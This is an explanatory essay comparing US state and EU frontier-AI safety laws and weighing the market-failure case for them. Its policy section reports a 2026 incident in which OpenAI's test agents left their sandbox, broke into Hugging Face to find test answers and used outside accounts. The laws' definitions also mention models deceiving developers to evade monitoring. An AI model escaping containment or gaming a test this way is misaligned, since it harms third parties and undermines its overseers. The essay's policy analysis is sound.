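# AI safety laws as public protection, state interference or a tax on developers

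## The laws in dispute and the two ways of describing them

AI safety laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to plan for catastrophic harm, publish those plans, and report serious incidents to a public authority. California enacted the first such state law in September 2025, followed by New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The European Union had already included related duties in its 2024 AI Act. Supporters describe these laws as protection for the public, while critics call them needless, an interference in private research, or a way to collect money from a rich industry.

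The same rule can be described in both ways. From 1 January 2027, a company that has trained one of the largest AI models must report any "critical safety incident" within 72 hours to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The rule comes from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the final text of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

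Described as protection, the rule gives the authorities information they might otherwise lack. If a model escapes its developer's control and someone dies as a result, the developer holds the logs and may for a while be the only party that understands the cause. Without a deadline, it could spend weeks with its lawyers before telling anyone, while other companies kept running models with the same weakness. Under the rule, the developer must tell a state office within three days, and that office can pass the report to other agencies. New York's legislators made a similar argument, calling timely reporting "essential to ensure that public authorities are promptly informed".

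The same three days can also be described as interference. Engineers who could be containing the failure have to help write a filing. The company must decide on partial facts whether the event meets a legal definition, because the three days begin as soon as it has grounds for a "reasonable belief" that it does. It risks scrutiny if it reports needlessly and a penalty if it fails to file a required report. A critic of California's similar bill, quoted in the Kiowa County Press, complained that its "vague disclosure and reporting mandates create a new layer of operational burdens".

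Both accounts are fair to the rule, but the statutory text trims each of them. The report itself needs little more than a date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short plain description, and the company may amend it later. The paperwork is light, then, and the hard part is deciding what qualifies. The list of qualifying events is also short:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or injury results;
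- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the deception case can trigger a report before any harm occurs. The theft of a model's weights, for example, would not count if it had not yet injured anyone. Critics therefore overstate the burden of the duty, and supporters overstate how much early warning it provides.

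### Which companies fall under the laws

New York's act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat, almost word for word, the main definitions in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the three statutes as apparently coordinated on purpose. The shared wording fits that reading, but legislators could also have copied another state's definitions without coordinating.

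All three begin with the foundation model, a general-purpose AI model trained on a broad body of data and adaptable to many tasks. A *frontier model* is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would need about four months.

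This threshold measures the size of a training run, which is at best a rough proxy for danger. Its advantage is that a company can work out in advance whether it will cross the line. California's legislators seem to have expected the number to become outdated. They required the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027, and wrote in the statute that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

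A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one, so a company can have duties before it has a product to sell. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents, but only large ones must publish a safety framework and summarise their risk assessments. The clause that penalises failures to publish or report also covers only large developers. A young company with an enormous training run and little revenue would therefore have to send New York an incident report within 72 hours, but would face no penalty under that clause for failing to send one.

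The definition of "catastrophic risk" sets the scope of nearly everything else in these laws. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The laws do not cover biased hiring software, chatbots that harm children or AI-made political adverts, which legislators have handled in separate bills.

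### What the companies owe

Four duties recur across these laws, though New York's act leaves one of them out.

The *safety framework* is a published document in which a large developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which a model would become dangerous, the measures the company takes when a model crosses one, the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company before release. The developer, not the state, sets the thresholds, and the law obliges it to follow the framework it wrote, with a civil penalty if it fails to. This is the central mechanism of all three state laws. How much it requires of a company depends on how demanding a framework the company writes, which is why people can read the same text as either a mild rule or an empty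 one. The company can revise the framework, so long as it publishes any material change within 30 days and gives its reasons.

Every frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators took part. Companies can include this information in a "system card", the technical document that commonly accompanies a new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

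Companies send the *incident report* to the state, and all three states exempt these reports from their public-records laws. The public gets a yearly official report with anonymised, aggregated information, which California's emergency office must produce from 2027, New York's new office from 2028 and the Illinois agency from 2029. California gives a company 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, while the other two states allow 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes this difference as a marked departure from the Californian model. In each state, companies must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the state a confidential summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally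 every three months.

*Whistleblower protection* covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers to punish these employees, or to bind them by contract to silence, when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. California goes further by shifting the burden of proof. Once an employee shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. New York's act has no whistleblower section, so employees there rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

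Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the framework and transparency rules, and must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result.

The European Union's AI Act also covers smaller models. It applies to general-purpose AI models and imposes heavier duties on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act applies regardless of a developer's revenue. It requires serious incidents to be reported "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours.

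| Law | Who falls under it | What the company owes | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency report, incident report within 15 days, whistleblower protection | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Safety framework, transparency report, incident report within 72 hours, statement of ownership | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
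| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Same thresholds | The same duties as in California, but incident report within 72 hours; statement of ownership; yearly independent audit | The public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General | 1 January 2027; safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data; for systemic risk also model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities; companies that build on the model; the public | 2 August 2025, with the Commission's enforcement powers set to begin a year later |

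The ownership statement in the New York and Illinois rows is the closest thing to a licence in any of the state laws. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current statement on file and has paid its share of the administrative costs. Neither statute gives the agency grounds to refuse a complete filing, so in practice the requirement works as a register.

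Other states are considering similar laws. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted laws. It describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state rules and tried to displace them. *Regulating the Frontier*, an October 2026 comparison of the three states by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, also finds that their laws have transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in common. That list omits whistleblower protection, which New York's act also lacks.

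### Five claims about the laws

Supporters make two claims. The simpler is that the laws protect the public, by making a catastrophe less likely or by helping the state respond sooner. The Daily Herald reported that at the signing of the Illinois law, its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared AI with cars, electricity and air travel, and said that government had responded to each by building safeguards. The comparison is a reason to want some safeguards, but it is not evidence that these ones will work. Neither is the lopsided vote, which LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records as 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate.

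Supporters also claim that the laws produce knowledge. The California Legislature wrote of building a "robust and transparent evidence environment", and New York's findings state that incident reporting helps people understand what AI does after release. This knowledge can benefit people who were never in danger, such as a researcher comparing several companies' frameworks or a legislator elsewhere deciding whether to regulate at all. The claim is stronger for published frameworks, which anyone can read, than for incident reports, which are held by a state office and made public a year later only as part of a total.

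One of the critics' three claims is that the laws are unnecessary. They can cite the California and New York legislatures, which both state in their findings that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily. Brookings, a research institution broadly sympathetic to SB 53, also observes that much of the law writes down what big companies already claim to do. The legislators answered that not all developers disclose enough, or in a consistent form. The disagreement is therefore about what companies would do, and keep doing, if no law required it. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, supported the Illinois bill, but this doesn't settle the question. Companies might well support a rule because it requires nothing new of them, or because it binds competitors who disclose less.

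Opponents claim that the laws do harm by interfering. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, put the RAISE Act on a list of the ten worst kinds of state AI policy. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, to veto the bill in June 2025, though it called the bill's goal laudable. Part of that objection is out of date, because Hochul negotiated amendments that brought the final act closer to California's SB 53. That law was a second attempt, after the veto of a broader bill, SB 1047.

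The last claim is that safety is a pretext for extracting payments from developers. Critics who make it can cite the shares of administrative costs that New York and Illinois charge to large developers, and the penalties in all three states. California's law has no such charge, so for that law they can cite only the penalties. Supporters of the laws also accuse opponents of putting money before the public. When he signed the Illinois law, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress had failed to act because many of its members "are captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

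People tend to hold the two favourable claims together and the three hostile ones together, but the truth of one mostly doesn't settle whether the others are true. If no company would report a serious incident unless the law forced it to, and the state used the reports to stop an attack, the law would be needed and would protect people. If the state also charged developers ten times what its oversight office cost, the complaint about money would be justified too. Nobody could fairly call a law that charged nothing a cash grab, but it would still be useless if the agency never read the reports it received.

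Interference and protection can also go together. A fire inspection interrupts a restaurant's evening but may prevent a fire, so the owner's complaint about the interruption doesn't show that the inspection was pointless. A legal duty can also interfere without protecting anyone, and this will be true of the Illinois audit if nobody can carry it out credibly in 2028. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that nobody, in Illinois or anywhere else, yet has the means to do so. If competent auditors appear by 2028, that objection will no longer apply, but it will still be unclear whether the audit is worth the time and money it takes from developers.

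The claims that a law "protects the public" and that it "is unnecessary" can both be true. If a company would have voluntarily sent a report that the law requires, the report may protect people even though the law adds nothing. If an existing statute or the threat of a lawsuit would have produced the same report more cheaply, the law works, but the state could have done without it. The two claims contradict each other only if "protects" means that the public is better protected than it would have been without the law. A supporter who means this has to explain what would have happened otherwise.

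## The market-failure argument for state intervention

Supporters who say these laws make people safer need a reason to expect that companies, left alone, would take too little care. The usual reason economists give is *market failure*, in which each company makes a sensible choice given its own costs and rewards, yet people as a whole end up worse off than they needed to be. This can happen even if nobody is greedy or reckless. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) lists externalities, information asymmetries, coordination failures and systemic risks among the standard grounds for regulating a market.

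### Public goods, externalities and hidden information

A *public good*, as economists use the term, is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can easily stop others from using. A sea wall protects the neighbour who refused to pay for it just as well as the one who paid, which gives everyone a reason to let someone else pay. A lower risk of an AI catastrophe has the same two properties. If a developer spends money to stop its model from helping someone make a biological weapon, everybody in range of the weapon benefits, and the developer can't send them a bill. (Published knowledge about how models fail is a public good too.)

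Politicians use "the public good" to mean whatever is good for people in general, but economists use the term differently. School lunches may serve the public good in the politicians' sense, but a lunch is not a public good in the economist's sense, because two children can't eat the same one. A fireworks display is, even though a city can do without it. If safety is a public good in the economist's sense, that explains why companies would supply too little of it, but it doesn't show that any particular law is worth having.

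An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. If a stranger uses a chatbot to attack a hospital's network and the hospital loses its records, that loss is an externality. Bad answers to a customer who paid for the same chatbot are not an externality, because the customer chose to buy it.

An *information asymmetry* exists when one party knows something that matters to another party's decision and the other can't find it out at reasonable cost. The seller of a used car, for example, usually knows more about the gearbox than the buyer. Similarly, an AI developer knows what its unreleased models did in testing, while customers, the public and legislators know little beyond what the developer has chosen to tell them.

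With these terms, the argument for a safety law has four premises:

1. Frontier models could do severe harm to people outside the company that built them.
2. Lawsuits after the event cannot make the developer bear the whole of that harm.
3. Competition punishes a company that slows down alone to take more care.
4. A state rule can correct this for less than the harm it prevents.

Self-interest would make developers careful if they expected to pay for all the harm they caused, and conscience might do the same if competition left them room to act on it. The market-failure argument for state intervention assumes that neither condition holds. It must also claim that intervention would cost less than the market failure, since a real failure can cost more to fix than to tolerate.

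### Harm to outsiders

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system that had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had affected customers' or partners' data.

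Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had been testing the hacking ability of several models, including an unreleased research prototype. The models had left the test environment and broken into Hugging Face to find the test answers. They had also used four accounts on four other online services.

Most of the burden fell on people who had no part in the test. Hugging Face's staff had to contain the intrusion and then, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. OpenAI bore some of the burden too. It tightened its internal controls, which slowed its research, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced it to pause model training.

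Days later, on 23 July, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives, naming the incident as an example. The bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems. According to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, the Department of Homeland Security could order the shutdown of a system it deemed capable of "catastrophic harm". Officials would therefore not have to wait for a disaster before acting.

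California's SB 53 was in force in July, but its loss-of-control clause did not apply because nobody died or was injured. State legislators have since proposed much stronger powers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes two bills from December. AB 1 would let the state's emergency office suspend a model's training, use or release, and SB 27 would let the same office limit the computing power a company devotes to frontier research.

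A sceptic can fairly answer that the harm in this incident was too small to support an argument that depends on severe harm. The victim, a company in the same industry, caught the intruder itself and was soon working with OpenAI on the repairs. Economists have long pointed out that two parties who can bargain easily don't need a regulator to divide the costs between them.

But parties can bargain only if they can identify each other. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police without knowing whose agents were responsible, and even after OpenAI came forward, outsiders depended on the company for details. Fortune (2026) reported that executives at other AI companies were pressing OpenAI to release more information, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was still investigating. If an accident had harmed a million strangers, none of them could have negotiated with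 the developer beforehand.

The best-known forecast of severity comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that the economic damage at Hugging Face was minimal, but worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, no better behaved than these, could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is one executive's estimate, and he was arguing for a policy when he made it. The incident is good evidence about who would pay for a loss of control, but much weaker evidence about how much they would pay.

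### What a lawsuit cannot recover

The ordinary remedy for harm to outsiders is to let them sue. If a company must pay for all the damage it does, it has a reason to prevent any damage that costs less to prevent than to repair, and no official has to tell it how. But this incentive is limited because a company can't pay more than it has.

Suppose that a firm with $5 billion in assets runs a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and that a precaution costing $100 million would remove the risk entirely. (The figures are invented.)

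| | For society | For the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Expected loss, at a 1% chance | $500 million | $50 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $100 million | $100 million |
| Net result of buying it | gain of $400 million | loss of $50 million |

Suppose a firm worth $5 billion has a 1% chance of causing a $50 billion accident and could eliminate that risk for $100 million. Society should want the precaution, because it prevents $500 million in expected harm. The firm's shareholders should not, because they can lose at most $5 billion, so the precaution saves them only $50 million in expected losses. The same is true of any precaution that eliminates the risk and costs between $50 million and $500 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court can't collect money the firm doesn't have. Raising the damages doesn't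 help, since the firm is already bankrupt at $5 billion. Requiring the precaution in advance does help, because the firm can easily pay $100 million before an accident but could never pay $50 billion after one.

The example depends heavily on the firm being small. A firm with more than $10 billion to lose would buy the precaution out of self-interest, and some frontier developers have far more than that. Google could pay the whole $50 billion. Shareholders would also lose the future profits that make a company worth more than its present assets, so a bankruptcy would hurt them more than the table suggests. On this view, liability works reasonably well for the companies that the state laws single out by revenue.

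That is a good objection to the numbers, but wealth solves only part of the problem. The harm may grow along with the companies, and damage on the scale that Amodei fears would exceed what most of them could pay. Victims also have to win in court. They must find out which model hurt them, show that the developer was at fault and persuade the court that the developer is liable for what a model did on its own or when a stranger used it. If they had only a one-in-ten chance of winning, a firm rich enough to pay the full $50 billion would expect to lose $50 million, the same as the poor firm, and would also skip the precaution.

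The Hugging Face case suggests how unsettled the law is. In *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, The Record expected the incident to raise questions about liability and disclosure standards. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and the two companies then cooperated. A victim outside the AI industry might have been less forgiving, but would also have had more trouble working out what had happened.

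Insurance could reduce the problem, because insurers can charge careless firms more. But a firm that can lose only $5 billion has no reason to buy $50 billion of cover unless the state requires it. Some people may prefer that requirement to a safety law, but it would still be a state rule.

### Slowing down alone

Competition might keep a company from being careful even if it wants to be. Suppose that two companies would both rather go slowly together than race. Each can win the market by racing if the other goes slowly, and will lose it by going slowly if the other races. Each therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up worse off than if they had gone slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading AI companies.

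Some people inside those companies describe their position in much the same way. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes a leading developer's statement that it would expect to slow down or pause if others near the frontier did so "in a verifiable manner". The condition matters because a company that can't check on its rivals can't know whether it is slowing down alone.

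Amodei's essay followed in September. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and that developers had to slow how quickly they made models more capable. They would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. He proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately, whatever other companies did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek an understanding with authoritarian states.

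Altman backed the proposal on behalf of OpenAI, as did Elon Musk for SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis for Google DeepMind. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that all three responded on the day the essay appeared. But rival companies that agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one.

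Six days after the essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued all four companies in a federal court in California. *Buist v. Anthropic* rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". The subscribers argue that if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than they would under competition, customers get less for their money. They are suing on behalf of paying subscribers nationwide and want a court order to stop the agreement, plus damages of three times their losses.

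Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer, the other executives' public replies as acceptance, and the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk. The complaint contains no leaked documents and does not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake.

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which, as a Lawfare article explains, weighs the benefits to competition against the harm to it. Safety doesn't fit easily into either category. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. An antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026)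 cited that case as a reason to doubt that agencies may accept any loss of competition in exchange for safety.

On one reading, the suit completes the case for a public rule. Competition stops a company from slowing down alone, and antitrust law may stop companies from slowing down together, so only the state can slow them down. The plaintiffs say much the same. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an exemption, and their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, complained of safety being controlled by "private self-serving agreements".

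On the other reading, the companies wanted a cartel and used safety as an excuse. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls their request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A Law360 headline reads *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant an exemption. A company in the lead has plenty to gain if its rivals agree not to catch up quickly, and *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed that everyone slow down.

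Public statements can't establish what the executives wanted. Still, the cartel reading weakens the case for regulation less than it might seem. It is a reason to refuse the companies an exemption, but the market-failure argument is for a rule that somebody other than the companies writes and enforces, which requires no exemption. The charge that companies also profit from public rules is a separate one. The cartel reading does weaken the companies' testimony. If the leaders would gain from a slowdown, their claim that competition forces them to hurry is poor evidence that it does. The 1,200 employees are somewhat better witnesses, though many of them presumably own shares.

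Some direct evidence points the other way. OpenAI paused its training after the Hugging Face incident without waiting for its rivals to do the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also describes competition that rewards care. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It probably works best for practices that are cheap to copy, however, and a pause after a public embarrassment costs a company less than a year of deliberate slowness. Amodei says in the same essay that the race to the bottom is "very real", and he asks for legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

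Perhaps the better objection is that companies can already cooperate more than they admit. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* argues that existing law leaves them more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption but thought that guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, had asked for such guidance in May, after the agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. If legal uncertainty is holding companies back, guidance from the Department of Justice would be a much smaller intervention than a new statute.

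Guidance may be enough for some kinds of cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) discusses joint testing, information sharing and resource pooling, all of which companies can do without holding back a product. A slowdown is harder because guidance can permit an agreement but can't make an unwilling company join or stop a member from leaving when it sees a chance to get ahead. The dilemma would return as soon as one company left, which is why supporters want a rule that binds everyone.

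### Whether a rule is worth its cost

Nothing so far shows that the state would do better than the market. Carvão and colleagues use the term *regulatory failure* for an intervention that misses its stated aim or does more harm than good. They write that a rule can discourage new products, protect established companies from newcomers, fix early guesses about a technology in law or drive firms to places with fewer rules. They also cite the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that regulation tends to serve the regulated industry, because a few companies with much at stake will lobby harder than millions of consumers who each have little at stake.

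Whether a law benefits society depends on how much risk it removes and how many firms must comply. If the law makes the invented firm take the $100 million precaution and this removes the whole risk, society gains $400 million. If it removes only a fifth of the risk, it prevents $100 million of expected harm and breaks even. If only one of ten firms is dangerous, but the state can't tell which and makes all ten buy the precaution, they spend $1 billion to prevent $500 million of expected harm. The most serious difficulty with the argument is that the ignorance that justifies regulating AI companies also makes it hard to regulate them well.

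One answer is to start by reducing officials' ignorance. A duty to publish risk assessments and report accidents costs far less than a duty to change the product, and what officials learn from it can help them find the one dangerous firm in ten. Waiting for better evidence has a drawback too. Carvão and colleagues describe the Collingridge dilemma, named after the scholar who set it out in 1980: people can still change a new technology's course before they know its effects, but by the time they know them, changing course has become expensive.

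Critics doubt that the state would stop at collecting information. The investor David Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state motor-vehicle offices that many Americans associate with queues and forms. Fortune (2026) replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can survive rules that are not worth their cost. Amodei answered more carefully that it was too simple to see all regulation as either a brake on technology or a check on corporate power, and said that "it's complicated and really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of".

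A law made in Sacramento or Washington doesn't bind a laboratory in China, so a rule that ends the race between American companies may leave the race between countries unchanged. Amodei's third step is meant to address this, though he admits it would be hard to verify that authoritarian governments were complying with an agreement. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls in the meantime. Without such an agreement, an American rule can still reduce the risk from American models, but the case for a severe slowdown is weaker than the case for precautions that only slightly reduce a developer's lead.

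The balance of costs and benefits therefore differs for each rule. Existing state laws probably cost developers little to obey, since developers write their own safety frameworks, but for the same reason the laws may reduce the risk only slightly. A power to shut a system down could prevent far greater harm, but an official who used it on a harmless model would impose heavy losses on the developer and everyone who relied on the model.

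## Whether safety laws produce scientific knowledge

If the existing state laws remove only a little risk directly, much of their value has to come from what people learn through them. Supporters reason in four steps:

1. Developers hold evidence about the risks of their models that outsiders lack.
2. A law can make developers release that evidence.
3. Researchers and officials can then check it and pool it across companies.
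4. Better evidence leads to better rules and safer models.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step. The later steps are less certain, because a company can fully comply with a disclosure law without releasing anything an outsider could check, and officials can ignore good evidence.

### Why companies keep findings to themselves

If a developer discovers that a common safety test misses a certain kind of deception and keeps the finding private, nobody else can use it. Once the developer publishes it, the finding becomes a public good, and the developer can no longer charge anyone for it.

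That gives the company a reason not to publish. It paid for the research, and its rivals would get the result free. A journalist might write an embarrassing story about the finding, and a lawyer might later use it as evidence that the company knew of a danger. Publishing can help a company attract recruits and customers, but mostly when the findings are good.

A disclosure law can make a company publish a study's results, but it doesn't make the study cheaper. Suppose a hypothetical study costs $3 million and would save each of five developers $1 million. Together they would gain a net $2 million, but none of them would pay for it alone. A disclosure law might even discourage the study, since a company that has to publish bad news has less reason to look for it. SB 53 guards against this to some extent because it requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so outsiders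 can at least notice when a developer has chosen not to look.

### What California's experts recommended

After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a report on how to regulate frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led the working group that published it in June 2025. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the group throughout.

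The group cited the tobacco industry, which concealed its knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, as a historical warning. It wrote that AI developers have "the most holistic information" about what their models can do and what risks they pose, and that policy would be better if outside experts and officials could see that information. The comparison fits cases where a company hides what it knows about a model's risks. But AI developers often don't know how dangerous a model is, and in those cases no law can make them disclose it.

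The group also wanted compulsory incident reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users, a combination it said "maximally grows the evidence base". It urged legislators to concentrate on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond that of older technology such as a search engine. Researchers can measure this, for example, by giving some novices a search engine and others a chatbot and comparing how far they get with a dangerous task.

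Anthropic, in its letter supporting SB 53, summed up the group's approach as "trust but verify". Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, a press release from July 2025 by the author of SB 53, gives the same approach as the basis for the bill's new disclosure duties. By September, however, legislators had cut much of the verifying. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists amendments they made to meet opponents' concerns, and four of them reduced what outsiders could learn:

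- Independent audits, which would have started in 2030, disappeared.
- Risk assessments for models in internal use no longer had to be public. The state's emergency office would get confidential summaries instead.
- Some kinds of incident now counted only if they had actually caused harm.
- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, including the outside "red-teamers" who attack a model to find its weaknesses.

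*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of California's law to lobbying by the technology industry. Wiener may have had little choice but to accept the changes, since Newsom had vetoed the broader bill the year before, and even a weak law yields more evidence than a vetoed one. But the changes left California relying more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie study co-authored by Cuéllar, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance far beyond the state.

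### What each channel yields

Outsiders can learn more from the transparency reports and frameworks than from the other documents SB 53 requires, because the reports and frameworks are public. Their results are harder to combine. The Assembly committee noted that the model cards companies were already publishing varied so widely in depth that some models could wrongly seem safer than others. SB 53 doesn't fix this, because it sets no standard for the tests or for how to present the results. One company may report how often its model completed a hacking task in ten attempts while another reports its best result out of fifty, and nobody can sensibly combine the two figures. The basic reports that smaller developers must publish are of almost no scientific interest.

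The quarterly summaries of internal-use risk could be more useful. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and the working group warned that capable systems may learn to deceive people and evade oversight. But only staff with a specific need to know may read these summaries, so researchers elsewhere will learn nothing from them. The state could learn something if its emergency office employs people who can judge the summaries.

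The narrow definition of an incident limits what incident reports can teach. The most instructive AI accident of 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face, didn't qualify, and Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that Wiener now calls this a mistake. Engineers in other fields learn a lot from near misses because they are far more common than disasters, but a law that counts mainly deaths and injuries doesn't collect most of that information.

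New York must issue annual public reports from 2028, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a report might well record no incidents. Readers couldn't tell whether nothing had gone wrong or whether the failures fell outside the definition of an incident. Even if a report did record incidents, the number would be of limited use to an engineer, who would want to know which model failed and which safeguard it got past. Anonymising the reports may make companies franker with the state, but it removes much of that detail. California also lets members of the public report incidents, as its experts recommended, but officials are only required to review developers' reports.

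CalCompute, a planned public cloud-computing cluster, is the one part of SB 53 meant to support new research. Universities lack the computing power to study AI at the scale of the big developers. Wiener had already proposed the cluster in SB 1047. SB 53 provides for a 14-member consortium of academics, labour representatives, public-interest advocates and technical experts. The consortium must give the legislature a plan by 1 January 2027, covering the cluster's cost, who would run it and who could use it. The University of California would host the cluster if possible and could accept private donations to pay for it.

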